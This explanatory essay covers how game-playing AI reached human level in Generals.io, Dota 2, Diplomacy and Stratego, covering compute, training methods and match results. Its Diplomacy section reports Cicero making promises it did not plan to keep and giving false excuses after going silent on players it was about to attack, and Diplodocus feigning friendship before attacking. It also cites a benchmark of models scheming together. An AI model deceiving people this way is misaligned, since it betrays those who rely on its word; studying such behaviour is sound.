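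### Generals.io, a smaller game with the same features

The online game Generals.io also has simultaneous moves, real-time play and fog of war, but its rules take about a minute to learn. Two players start with one general each on a grid of up to 23×23 cells. On each turn, a player can move units from one cell to a neighbouring one. Armies that collide lose units one for one, and a player wins by capturing the enemy general.

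Players see only their own cells and those next to them, but a scoreboard shows how much land and how many units the opponent has. Each turn lasts half a second, and both players' moves take effect at the same time.

This game is still enormous by the usual measure, the number of end points in its game tree. A player often has hundreds of legal moves, and the agent's training games averaged about 730 turns. If each of the two players had only 100 moves per turn, a game of that length would have a tree with 100^1,460, or 10^2,920, end points, compared with about 10^360 for Go.

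Straka, Lisý and Schmid trained a superhuman Generals.io agent in seven days on four graphics chips, or 28 chip-days (*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Training the AlphaStar league took about 17,000 chip-days, roughly 600 times as many, although the 2026 chips were much faster.

### Why a faster simulator mattered

An earlier agent by Straka and Schmid needed much more help. It first imitated 16,320 human games, then trained against a small group of its past versions, with extra rewards for gaining land, units and castles. It won 54.8 percent of 529 games against Human.exe, the best hand-written program, but about 10 percent of its games against the best human players.

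In *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, Straka (2026) traced most of these problems to a lack of practice games. An untrained agent moves at random and almost never captures a general on a full-size board, so it rarely gets a win to learn from. The old simulator was too slow to make up for this with more games.

Straka and colleagues rewrote the simulator so that the game, the network and the training all ran on the graphics chip, without sending data between it and the main processor. At its fastest, the new simulator could run 42.8 million turns per second on one chip, about 4,900 times the old simulator's best speed. To check the rules, they replayed 10,000 human games, and the simulator's board matched the real game's after every turn.

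The final agent trained on about 40 billion turns. Just generating them would have taken more than seven weeks at the old simulator's top speed. The new simulator could have generated them in about 15 minutes on one chip, which left nearly all of the week for the network to choose moves and learn.

More speed alone did not solve the problem of random play, so training began with the generals only two to six steps apart. At that distance, even a poor agent captures the enemy general fairly often. Once the agent won at least 60 percent of 512 test games against an opponent that moved at random, training moved to the next distance. The last of the five stages used the normal distance of at least 17 steps.

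The agent learned without human games, extra rewards or a league, and always trained against its current self. But its designers gave it a record of what it had seen earlier in the game, such as the location of the enemy general. They also deployed an average of the network's weights over roughly the last thousand training rounds instead of the latest version. Straka and colleagues suspect that this average retains the ability to handle opponents that the latest version no longer meets, so it may partly replace a league.

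Extra rewards were still useful when training was short. In a separate experiment, agents trained with them led those trained without them by about 150 rating points after 24 hours, but by only about 90 after 48 hours. This fits the idea that such help can substitute for practice.

### How strong is the Generals.io agent?

The agent played 1,147 ranked games against people and other programs between April and June 2026, winning 82.5 percent and finishing first in all ten weekly rankings. Including a few later games, its record was 189–67 against Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, and 32–18 against shimatetsu. If the players were equally skilled, a score at least as good as the first would almost never happen by chance, and one at least as good as the second would happen about 3 percent of the time.

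This is better evidence than AlphaStar's matches provided. The agent kept the same network throughout, and both top players knew it was a program, so Mithraaaa had 256 games to look for a weakness. The limit of one move per half-second also rules out the bursts of speed that made AlphaStar's matches unfair. A program can still use every turn without tiring or misclicking, so speed may have helped a little.

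However, the standard of human play is much lower in Generals.io than in StarCraft. Generals.io has several thousand active players, while StarCraft has full-time professionals and has offered tens of millions of dollars in prize money. If as many people trained as hard at Generals.io as at StarCraft, someone might beat this agent.

### Simultaneous moves and fog as barriers

The Generals.io result is strong evidence that simultaneous moves and fog of war do not by themselves keep programs below human level. The game has both, and plain self-play was enough to reach that level, even though self-play can, in theory, cycle through strategies without improving. OpenAI Five, which plays Dota 2, and a recent Stratego agent also learned without human games.

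AlphaStar may still have needed its league and human data. In StarCraft II, building aircraft helps an agent only after it has learned to use them, a problem that does not arise in Generals.io because it has only one kind of unit. Generals.io probably also has fewer strategies that beat each other in a cycle, and its players do not have to divide their attention between a camera, an economy and several battles. Results from Generals.io therefore cannot show how hard these problems are, or whether they become harder in combination.

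More training might also reduce the need for human data in StarCraft II. The agent that did badly without human data trained for at most 10 billion steps, fewer than the Generals.io agent used for a much simpler game. But StarCraft II takes far more computation to simulate, and nobody has shown that plain self-play would work.

AlphaStar reached Grandmaster in StarCraft II seven years before anyone built a superhuman agent for Generals.io, although Generals.io is simpler in almost every way. DeepMind had put a large team on StarCraft II, while the Generals.io project began as a master's thesis.

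## Dota 2 and long games played in teams

Dota 2 has simultaneous moves and fog of war, like StarCraft II, but its games last about 45 minutes instead of ten, and each side is a team of five. The AI company OpenAI began working on Dota 2 around the end of 2016 because it seemed out of reach for existing training methods. In April 2019 its program OpenAI Five beat the world champions using one of those methods with far more computing power.

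Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. Heroes grow stronger by using the gold and experience they collect from killing enemies, including weak soldiers that the computer controls. A team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. Teammates share what they can see of the map.

### Counting the decisions

Dota 2 runs at 30 frames per second, and OpenAI Five chose an action for each hero every fourth frame. Over a 45-minute game, that is about 20,000 decisions per hero, compared with about 40 for each player in a chess game. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, counted an average of 8,000 to 80,000 available actions per decision, depending on the hero. Even at 8,000, a single hero would have about 10^78,000 possible sequences of actions in a game.

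As in StarCraft II, such figures exaggerate the difficulty. A hero in the world championship match had only about eight kinds of action available at a time, such as moving, attacking or casting a particular spell. The thousands come from combining these with targets and short delays. A year earlier, OpenAI (2018) counted about 1,000 valid actions, leaving out some of these combinations. It also noted that most actions in Dota 2 matter little by themselves, while almost every move in Go is strategic.

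### Credit assignment and discounting

The number of decisions looked like the bigger obstacle because it made credit assignment, working out which decisions led to a result, harder. Suppose a hero crosses the map in the tenth minute to defend a tower, and the team wins 35 minutes later. That hero makes almost 16,000 more decisions in between, and the other nine heroes each make as many. The value of defending the tower shows up in the win rate only after enough games for everything else to average out.

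Training methods usually simplify this by discounting, which gives later rewards less weight. A reward that arrives n decisions later counts for γ^n of its full value, where γ is a number slightly below 1. The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the program in effect counts rewards over about that many decisions. Each decision covers 0.133 seconds of play, which gives a time span of

H = 0.133 seconds / (1 − γ).

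During an early run, OpenAI raised the discount factor, γ, from 0.998 to 0.9997. This lengthened the half-life of a reward, the delay at which it counts half as much as an immediate one, from 46 seconds to five minutes. The longest half-life in the paper that introduced the training method was half a second.

These spans are still much shorter than a game. At the start of a 45-minute game, a three-minute span gives a win at the end less than a millionth of its full weight. A 14-minute span, the longest in OpenAI Five's training, gives it about 4 percent. The program therefore needed other rewards during the game.

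### How OpenAI Five learned

OpenAI's researchers gave the program extra rewards, called shaped rewards, for things good players try to do. A hero received 5 points for a win and 0.006 for each unit of gold, and lost 1 for dying. The whole team received points for destroying enemy buildings. Early in the game, collecting 1,000 gold was worth more than winning. All rewards except the one for winning shrank by 40 percent every ten minutes, because heroes collect far more of them late in the game. The program also subtracted the other team's average reward, so the two teams could not both gain from the same events.

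With five heroes there was a second credit problem, because a hero might receive a reward for something a teammate did. A setting called team spirit, written τ, controlled how much the heroes shared:

hero's reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average.

If one hero earns 5 points and the other four earn nothing, the team average is 1. With τ at 0.3, the first hero gets 3.8 points and the others get 0.3 each. With τ at 1, everyone gets 1. Low values worked best early in training, when heroes were still learning to fight, and OpenAI raised τ to 1 over time.

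The program learned through proximal policy optimization, or PPO. Its neural network gave each possible action a probability and predicted how much reward was still to come. Training made an action more likely if it led to more reward than predicted, and less likely if it led to less. Any single result could be luck, so PPO limited the size of each change. For example, training stopped raising a 10 percent probability at about 12 percent until the program had new games to learn from.

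Each hero had its own copy of the same recurrent network, which carries a memory from one decision to the next. A copy could therefore use what it had seen of an enemy after that enemy disappeared into the fog. The program learned by self-play, without copying human games. Like AlphaStar, it also trained against its past versions, which were its opponents in 20 percent of its games. Cooperation was easier than it would be for five strangers because the copies had almost the same information and eventually the same reward. OpenAI Five could also play on teams with people, although it had never trained for that.

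During training, up to 1,536 graphics chips updated the network while tens of thousands of processor cores ran games. According to OpenAI (2019), the program played about 45,000 years' worth of Dota 2 in ten months. Berner and colleagues put the computation at 770 petaflop/s-days by the time of the championship match, or about 7 × 10^22 operations. One petaflop/s-day is a day of work at 10^15 operations per second. That figure covers only the updates to the network, which were roughly 30 percent of the cost. Most of the rest went on running the games and choosing the heroes' actions.

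The game kept changing during training because its publisher, Valve, released updates and OpenAI added features it had originally left out. Starting again each time would have cost too much, so the researchers modified the trained network more than twenty times, a process they called surgery. When they added an input, for example, they set its connections to zero so that the network behaved exactly as before and could gradually learn to use the input.

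OpenAI later trained a new network from scratch using the final setup. Training took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days, and the new network won over 98 percent of its games against OpenAI Five. Most of the original ten months therefore went into finding the right setup, and a fifth of the original computation was enough once OpenAI had it.

### The matches

| Date | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|
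| 11 August 2017 | Dendi, one against one | Won 2–0 |
| 5 August 2018 | Five strong players, four with professional experience | Won 2–1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | Lost 1–2 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming and a team of Chinese stars | Lost both games |
| October 2018 to February 2019 | Team Lithium, SG Esports and Alliance | Won all 10 games |
| 13 April 2019 | OG, the world champions | Won 2–0 |
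| 18–21 April 2019 | 3,193 public teams | Won 7,215 of 7,257 games |

OpenAI started with a much simpler one-on-one version, which a player wins by killing the opponent twice or destroying a tower. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) dates its first learning results to 1 March 2017. By August the program had beaten several top professionals, including the former world champion Danil Ishutin, known as Dendi.

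People disagreed about what this meant for the full game. Irpan (2017) wrote in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot* that computers would need new ideas to play such games competently. But Jonathan Raiman, who worked on the project, told Synced (2018) that the team had begun to think the same algorithm might be enough if they could combine enough computers.

A year later, at The International, the game's annual world championship, OpenAI Five lost five-against-five games to two strong teams. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) reported that OpenAI Five had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each game. Both teams also spent some time trapping its heroes in situations it had not learned to escape, according to PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players*. OpenAI attributed the system's improvement by April 2019 mainly to eight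 times as much training.

OpenAI Five had won its previous ten games against professional teams before it beat OG twice. The two wins over OG would be weak evidence alone, since an equally good team would win both games a quarter of the time, but it would win all twelve only about once in 4,000 tries. OpenAI Five was clearly at top-human level under the rules of these matches and may well have been superhuman, though OG had only two games to look for weaknesses.

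The public games tested OpenAI Five for such weaknesses. It won 99.4 percent of them, counting 3,140 that people abandoned, and 99.0 percent without those. Twenty-nine teams won 42 games between them, so at least one team won more than once. Berner and colleagues don't describe how these teams won, so it's hard to tell whether anyone had found a reliable trick like the one that beats KataGo.

People did find such tricks against the one-player program in 2017, after playing it more than 1,000 times at a public event. Sumail, one of the best players in the world at this version, had just called the program unbeatable. One trick was to make the computer-controlled soldiers chase the player around the map until the program's tower fell. Another was to buy two items that made the player's hero much faster at the start.

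### Seventeen heroes

The match against OG left out a lot of the normal game. Players could choose from only 17 of the 117 heroes and could not use items that let one player control several units. The program also followed fixed rules for buying items, improving abilities and delivering purchases, so it did not have to learn these tasks.

The small pool of heroes probably mattered most. Teams take turns choosing heroes before a game, and 17 heroes allow only 4.9 million possible pairs of teams. OpenAI computed the program's estimated chance of winning with each pair in advance and used the results to choose its heroes. In the first game, the program's estimate rose from 53 to 65 percent after OG's first choice. With all 117 heroes there would be about 2 × 10^16 pairs, far too many to check this way. OG may have had its own reasons for that choice, though, since WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate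 reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* described OG's line-up as designed to exploit the program's supposed weaknesses.

It's unclear how much harder the full set of heroes would have been to learn. In a small experiment that covered only the early stages of training, learning with 80 heroes was only about 20 percent slower than with 17. But when OpenAI tried to expand the main program to as many as 25 heroes, the new ones reached about the level of the top 5 percent of players after several weeks of training, and were not improving fast enough to reach professional level before the match. The second result is better evidence about top-level play, and it suggests that OpenAI Five was still some way from mastering the normal game.

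The program also read positions, health and other data directly from the game, while people have to look around the map and click to find some of this information. Its average reaction time was 217 milliseconds, against about 250 for people in simple laboratory tests. The difference is small, and was much larger in June 2018, when the program reacted in 80 milliseconds. But the program could read everything visible at every decision, which must have helped in fights involving all ten heroes.

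A stricter test was supposed to take place in 2026. In November 2025 Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, proposed a match between its Grok 5 model and the best human team at League of Legends, a game much like Dota 2. Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025) reported that the model would watch through a camera, with its reaction time and click rate limited to average human levels. The world champions, T1, accepted. By early December 2026, no match or date had been reported. Challenges can lapse for many reasons, so the lack of a match is little evidence of whether Grok 5 could have won.

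### Did the long games delay the win?

OpenAI had expected to need hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a program chooses broad goals and then works out the smaller steps, but it didn't. When the researchers continued training a skilled version of their Dota 2 program to count rewards over longer time spans, it played better. This held up to the longest span they tried in that experiment, which was between six and twelve minutes.

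But shaped rewards had made the problem much easier by giving the program feedback within seconds or minutes. The writer gwern noted in 2018 that its time horizons were still "absurdly short". In a small experiment, Berner and colleagues rewarded the program only for winning or losing and lengthened its time horizon to an hour. It learned more slowly and reached a rating of 155, compared with about 105 for a hand-written program that could beat beginners and 254 for the version that beat OG. With a gap of about 8 points, the stronger side wins 80 percent of games, so 155 was far below professional level. Nobody tested how good the program would have become with the full amount of training.

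The lengths of the early matches also suggest that the program was weak in long games. Up to August 2018, all seven of its wins in major five-against-five games took less than 32 minutes, and all five of its losses took more than 35. Its style may explain some of this pattern, because it tended to force big fights early and could not recover if it fell behind. By October it had beaten Team Lithium in two games of more than 48 minutes each.

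Any delay caused by the length of Dota 2 games was short. OpenAI was collecting recordings of expert games by November 2016, about two and a half years before the match against OG. Chinook took five years to win the checkers title, and the Deep Blue project took eight to beat Kasparov, in games with far fewer decisions. Dota 2 had only come out in 2013. Training on long games required more computation, so the same project might have failed with the computers of a decade earlier. But a forecaster who ranked games by the number of decisions would have expected AI to take much longer than three years after Go to win at Dota 2.

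## Diplomacy and negotiation

In the board game Diplomacy, each of the seven players needs help from rivals, though only one can win. Dota 2 players, by contrast, cooperate only with teammates, who share their goal. In 2022, Meta's program Cicero scored more than twice as much as its average opponent in an online Diplomacy league, but it didn't clearly surpass the best players.

### How the game works

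The board is a map of Europe just before the First World War, with 34 supply centres among its 75 provinces. A player wins by controlling 18 centres. Each player starts with three or four centres and one unit for each, and can build more units after capturing more centres.

Every turn in Diplomacy begins with private talks between pairs of players, who can promise anything because no rule makes them keep their word. Then all the players write down their orders and reveal them at the same time. A unit can stay where it is, move to a neighbouring province, carry an army across water or support another unit, including a rival's.

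Players in Diplomacy negotiate mainly to get other players' units to support their attacks. Every unit is equally strong, so one unit cannot push another out of a province alone. With a second unit in support, the attack succeeds by two to one unless the defender has support too. France might ask Germany for help against England. If Germany agrees but then attacks France, France finds out only when everyone reveals their orders.

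A unit in Diplomacy has 26 legal orders on average (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*). A player with ten units can choose from about 10^14 combinations of orders. If all 34 centres had a unit, there would be about 10^48 combinations in a single turn. But games are short compared with StarCraft II or Dota 2. In the tournament Bakhtin and colleagues ran, each player gave a full set of orders only about 20 times per game.

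Many games end in a draw or at a time limit. A common scoring system then squares each player's number of centres and divides by the sum of the squares. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would score 66, 23 and 11 percent. An equal share among seven players is 14.3 percent.

### Why self-play is not enough

In an even two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium strategy at least breaks even on average against any opponent, so it doesn't matter which one self-play finds. It can matter when players gain by cooperating. Suppose two allies can capture a province only if both attack the same one, and they can go north or south. Both always going north is an equilibrium, as is both always going south, because neither ally gains by switching alone. A program that settled on north in self-play will succeed every time with a copy of itself, but will fail every time with a human ally if people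 go south.

More training cannot fix this, because nothing in the rules shows which convention people use. Language is the clearest example, since nothing would lead two programs that learned to communicate only with each other to use English. The problem mostly didn't arise in six-player poker because the players have few ways to help each other.

An earlier program, DORA, learned Diplomacy without human games, much as AlphaZero learned Go, but calculated an approximate equilibrium each turn instead of using AlphaZero's tree search. Bakhtin and colleagues describe it as superhuman in a two-player version. In the seven-player game without messages, it averaged a score of 13 percent against people, slightly less than an equal one-seventh share, and ranked 32nd of the 43 players with at least five games. Players move simultaneously in both versions, so that alone can't explain the poor result.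 A related program that started from human games did somewhat better against other programs but still drifted away from human play as it trained.

### The game without messages

Some people play Diplomacy without talking, so they can signal their intentions only through their orders. Diplodocus, which Bakhtin and colleagues built for this version, combined self-play with a model of how people play. A network first learned to predict human orders from records of past games. The program then balanced these predictions against the expected results, using a method called piKL. In its simplest form, the probability of choosing action a is

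P(a) ∝ h(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ),

where h(a) is the probability that a person would choose the action, Q(a) is the score it is expected to lead to, and λ sets how closely to follow human habits. For example, suppose people choose order A 90 percent of the time and order B 10 percent, but B raises the expected score by 0.1, or ten percentage points. With λ at 0.1, the formula gives B a probability of 23 percent. With λ at 0.01, it chooses B almost every time.

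Diplodocus used a range of values for λ to predict its opponents' moves, because some people play by habit and others calculate more carefully. It used a low value for its own orders, so it could predict roughly human behaviour from everyone else and still choose a strong reply.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested DORA, BRBot and two versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. BRBot had trained to play as well as possible against the network's imitation of people. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. The table shows some of the results, with margins of one standard error. The ranking adjusts for opponents' strength and the country each player had.

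| Player | Games | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Highest-ranked person | 13 | 25% ± 6% | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| Fifth-ranked player, a person | 57 | 22% ± 3% | 5 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The five-point gap between Diplodocus-High and the person who played 57 games is about one standard error, so it could easily be luck. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledged that the results did not prove Diplodocus better than the best people. Three expert players also judged the programs' games without knowing which program was which. Each chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program and a version of it as the one they would most like to work with. Diplodocus therefore probably played at top-human level in 2022, within a pool that ranged from beginners to experts.

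Diplodocus could also win people's trust without words. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, describes one such game in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising AI behaviour. Diplodocus, playing Italy, moved into one of Zijlstra's home centres, which people usually treat as an act of war. It then repeatedly supported Zijlstra's units for no tactical reason, which looked like an offer of friendship. When Zijlstra began cooperating and left a few positions open, Diplodocus attacked.

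### How Cicero chose its moves and messages

Cicero played the full game, with private messages in English. It combined a planner like the one in Diplodocus with a language model, a network that predicts and generates text. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe how the parts worked together:

1. Cicero predicted every other player's orders. A network trained on human games estimated what people would do given the board and the conversation so far, and piKL shifted these estimates towards orders that would benefit the player in question.
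2. It chose the orders that would do best against those predictions, with a small penalty for departing from what a person would do after the same conversation.
3. For each message, it formed an intent, which was a set of orders for itself and for the recipient. Its own part was what it currently planned to do. The recipient's part was whatever would help Cicero most among the orders the recipient might plausibly choose.
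4. The language model wrote several possible messages to match the intent. If the plan was to move into Bulgaria with the recipient's support, for example, it might ask for that support and offer something in return.
5. Filters discarded messages that were nonsense, contradicted the intent or would hurt Cicero's position, such as a warning to the player it was about to attack.
6. Cicero updated its plan whenever it sent or received a message, and played the latest version when time ran out.

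The language model had 2.7 billion parameters, or adjustable weights. The researchers trained it first on internet text and then on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 online Diplomacy games. To teach it to write from a plan, they needed to know what each message was about, so they trained a second model to predict two players' orders from their conversation. They trained this second model only on exchanges in which the players seemed to be telling the truth, then used its predictions to label every message.

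The plans made the messages more useful. In 126 test situations, experts found 93 percent of the language model's messages consistent with Cicero's plan before any filtering, compared with 76 percent for a version that saw neither the plan nor the board. The filter for nonsense caught only 83 percent of it in a small test, and the filter for contradictions caught only 65 percent.

In one example, Cicero, playing France, offered to end a fight with England, and its orders depended on the reply. If England agreed, Cicero predicted an 85 percent chance that England would withdraw, and pulled back its own fleet. If England replied angrily, Cicero predicted an attack, so it kept its armies on the coast to defend and sent its fleet to attack Edinburgh. If England agreed only if Cicero left two important provinces, Cicero kept its armies there because leaving would have made it too vulnerable.

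### Forty games online

Cicero played 40 games of Diplomacy in an online league between August and October 2022, against 82 people who did not know a program was taking part. Its average score was 25.8 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10 percent of those who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league.

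The comparison with 12.4 percent slightly overstates how well Cicero played. The seven scores in a game add up to 100 percent, so if Cicero averages 25.8 percent, the other six players must average 12.4. A fairer benchmark is the 14.3 percent that seven equal players would each score. Cicero still did much better than that, although it is easier to beat a league's average player than its best one.

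These results don't show superhuman play. One of the 18 people who played at least five games ranked above Cicero, and 40 games is a small sample when scores vary so much. Diplodocus's average had a standard error of four points after 50 games, so Cicero's could easily have been off by as much. The league also allowed only five minutes of negotiation per turn, which Bakhtin and colleagues thought helped hide Cicero's mistakes. Like AlphaStar's opponents on the ladder, Cicero's didn't know they were facing a program, so they couldn't look for its weaknesses.

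Dharna and colleagues nonetheless call both Diplodocus and Cicero superhuman. The best evidence for Cicero comes from a later study, *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024), in which it won nearly all of two dozen games, including against top players. This time people were trying to spot the program and could do so reliably, but they still lost. However, the human players spent about 200 person-hours on the games in total, or roughly eight per game. If a game lasted two to three hours, only three or four of the seven players were people, and copies of Cicero probably filled the other places. That would have given Cicero several chances to win each game and left people with few human allies. These results make superhuman play more plausible, but a clean test would put one copy of Cicero against six of the best players over many games.

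### Tactics and persuasion

Wongkamjan and colleagues found that Cicero mostly did not win by negotiating well. In 180 games, seven copies of Cicero played each other. Four could not send messages, and the other three sent normal messages, messages only about game actions, or random messages from old games. The best kind of message added only 0.2 supply centres compared with random ones, and the true effect could have been zero, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

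This is strong evidence that messages added little among copies of Cicero, but people may respond to them differently. A silent player in a human league might struggle to find allies, and the 180 games could not test this. The games against people suggested that Cicero was a limited negotiator, since it was less persuasive than the human players. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said of Cicero in *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, an article from the University of Southern California's Viterbi engineering school, "If you pay attention to what it's saying over the game, it's garbage."

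Cicero also planned its messages around the current turn, without considering how they might affect a relationship later in the game. Good human players may spend many turns building trust before using it. Cicero got good results without doing this deliberately, because its tactics were better than most people's.

### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as largely honest and helpful to the player it was talking to, but Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Deceived Players to Reach Diplomacy Top 10%*, wrote that Cicero learned to make promises it never intended to keep. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as deception. If Cicero agreed to move to Sweden, then later changed its plan and moved elsewhere without telling its ally, the original message matched its plan when sent. Wongkamjan and colleagues would still count this as a broken commitment, because the ally acted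 on false information.

Cicero's design made it fairly honest about the current turn, but not about later ones. Its intent for future turns came from a network that imitated people, not from its planner. Cicero could therefore promise help next year without planning to give it. It hadn't exactly decided to break such a promise, but an ally would have been wrong to rely on it.

Cicero could also mislead people by saying nothing. Zijlstra says that it often stopped messaging a player it was about to attack, because the filters rejected every honest message as harmful to its plan. On the next turn, if it still planned to cooperate, it would often apologise and claim not to have seen the player's message in time. This false excuse often worked the first time. People write the same thing after a silence, so the language model had probably copied it from them. Wongkamjan and colleagues found human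 players more deceptive than Cicero, so "largely honest" is a fair description by comparison, but the claim that Cicero did not deceive people is wrong.

### Language models as players

General-purpose language models can now play Diplomacy without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) gave models a written description of the board and a list of legal moves. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small language model. Kimi-K2 and OpenAI's o3 did best, and larger models generally did better than smaller ones. But between 6 and 14 percent of the models' orders were invalid. No people took part, so the scores don't show how the models compare with human players.

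The models also needed advice that an experienced player would find obvious. Mistral-Small, another small model, initially ordered its units to stay put 59 percent of the time. More aggressive instructions cut this to 24 percent. With the same instructions, Devstral-Small won nine of ten games as France, up from three of ten. Such large gains from rewording suggest that the models were far from the limit of their ability, and that their scores depended partly on the instructions.

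*DipLLM* (2025) reports that a language model trained specifically for Diplomacy outperformed Cicero in the version of the game without messages, while using 1.5 percent as much data. This result is evidence of progress in tactics, but it doesn't cover negotiation.

As of early December 2026, no general-purpose language model appears to have beaten top players in the full game of Diplomacy. The closest recent comparison is *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), which used a different game of conquest and negotiation. People won 41.5 percent of their games, significantly more than the language-model agents used for comparison. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) describes models carrying out elaborate secret schemes together in the social deduction game Blood on the Clocktower, though they still had trouble with long-term strategy. Those models played only each other. Newer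 models might do very well at Diplomacy against people, particularly with a planner like Cicero's, but this needs testing.

### Did negotiation delay machines?

To play the full game, a program needed a language model that could write passable English, and none could have joined Cicero's league without one. Bakhtin and colleagues cite a Diplomacy program from 1988, and several later programs negotiated in a formal code that ordinary players do not use. But Cicero's messages seem to have added little to its strength, so better language alone would probably not have produced a strong player much earlier.

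Both Cicero and Diplodocus also needed a good model of human behaviour. DORA was superhuman with two players, but did badly when it had to cooperate with people it had never learned to predict. Cicero could learn from records of 125,261 human games. Human data helped AlphaStar discover strategies it might have found by itself, but self-play in Diplomacy cannot discover human conventions. A new negotiation game without such records could therefore be much harder for this method, even if its rules were simpler.

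Programs became strong at the silent game and the full game at about the same time, which suggests that negotiation was not the main obstacle. Diplodocus, which played the silent game, and Cicero, which played the full one, both appeared in late 2022, about three years after the first Diplomacy program to use deep learning to imitate people. The gap was short partly because the two projects shared researchers and methods, so Meta could reuse work. It might have been longer in leagues that give players days to negotiate, because people would have had more time to use their advantage in persuasion and to notice Cicero's contradictions.

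## Stratego and hidden information on a large scale

Diplomacy players hide their plans, but everyone can see where the units are and what they can do. In the board game Stratego, players can see where the enemy pieces are but not which pieces they are. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of over 10^33 possible ways, compared with 1,326 possible starting hands in Texas hold'em. DeepMind's program DeepNash reached expert level in 2022 but lost to the best players. In 2025 Ataraxos, a program by university researchers that cost less than $8,000 to train, beat the most successful player in the game's history by 15 wins to one, with four draws.

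The board has 10×10 squares, eight of which are lake squares that no piece can enter. Each player fills the nearest four rows with pieces, and the players then take turns moving one piece, usually by one square. Moving onto an enemy piece starts a battle, in which both players reveal their pieces. The lower-ranked piece usually leaves the board, and both leave if their ranks are equal. But Bombs, which cannot move, defeat every attacker except a Miner, and the weak Spy captures the Marshal, the highest-ranked piece, if the Spy is the attacker. Whoever captures the enemy Flag wins.

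### What the large numbers count

Some of the 40 pieces are identical, including eight Scouts, six Bombs and five Miners, so the number of arrangements is

40! / (8! × 6! × 5! × 4! × 4! × 4! × 3! × 2!) ≈ 1.4 × 10^33.

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) gives 10^66 as the number of combinations for each player, but that figure is for both players together.

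The most widely quoted number for Stratego is 10^535. Perolat and colleagues describe it as both the size of the game tree and the number of possible states. The second description is wrong, and Popular Science's *Here’s how a new AI mastered the tricky game of Stratego* repeated it. Schadd calculated in a 2011 doctoral thesis that Stratego has at most about 10^115 positions, far fewer than the 10^170 in Go. DeepMind (2022) correctly labels 10^535 as game-tree complexity in a comparison table.

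Even as an estimate of tree size, the figure is uncertain. Players have only about 22 legal moves per turn, compared with 35 in chess and 250 in Go. Schadd took an average length of 318 plies from a database of 4,500 human games, and allowed for 30 captures of unknown pieces with about seven possible outcomes each. That gives 22^318 × 7^30, or about 10^452. The same formula gives 10^535 if games last 381 plies and players have 21.7 moves. The two estimates differ by a factor of 10^83, possibly because of a typo, since 318 and 381 differ only in the order of their digits. DeepMind's table also lists about 1,000 turns per game, which would make the tree larger than 10^1,300.

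All these estimates are huge because Stratego games are long. If chess games lasted 381 plies, the chess tree would have about 10^588 end points.

### Why poker's methods did not carry over

The hidden pieces were a more serious obstacle. Poker programs worked out a strategy for every hand that either player might hold. A computer listing a billion Stratego arrangements per second would need more than 40 quadrillion years to finish.

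The number of possible arrangements falls during play. A piece that has moved cannot be a Bomb or the Flag, and every battle reveals two pieces. Once only ten enemy pieces remain unknown, there are at most 10!, or about 3.6 million, possibilities. But by then a player has usually made many decisions that depended on guessing well.

Few people had worked on Stratego programs, while computer Go had attracted far more effort. According to Schadd, Stratego programs in 2011 played at amateur level, and the annual computer tournament attracted six entrants on average.

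### DeepNash

DeepNash learned by self-play, without human games, and did not search during play. To keep self-play from cycling through the same strategies, it used regularization, here a penalty for moving away from a reference strategy.

Perolat and colleagues illustrate their method with matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium both show heads half of the time. The method changes the reward for choosing action a, when the opponent chooses b, from r to

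r − η ln(π(a)/ρ(a)) + η ln(π′(b)/ρ′(b)),

where π(a) is how often the player currently chooses a, ρ(a) is how often the reference strategy would, and π′ and ρ′ are the same for the opponent. The number η sets the size of the penalty. With η at 0.2, a player who shows heads 90 percent of the time when the reference is 50 percent loses 0.12 points for each heads and gains 0.32 for each tails, which pulls the player back towards the reference.

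With this penalty, the two strategies are certain to settle, but usually not at the equilibrium, so the method makes the result the new reference and starts again. In one example, the reference for both players was to show heads 99.9 percent of the time. The first round ended with one player showing heads 90 percent of the time and the other 26 percent. A second round brought them to about 47 and 39 percent, and further rounds brought both closer to 50. The method provably reaches the equilibrium if every step is exact, but in Stratego a neural network could only approximate the steps.

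The network also gave every legal move, even terrible ones, at least a small probability, so an opponent could make harmless waiting moves until DeepNash blundered. The researchers therefore trained it further with the unlikely moves removed and added filters for obvious mistakes.

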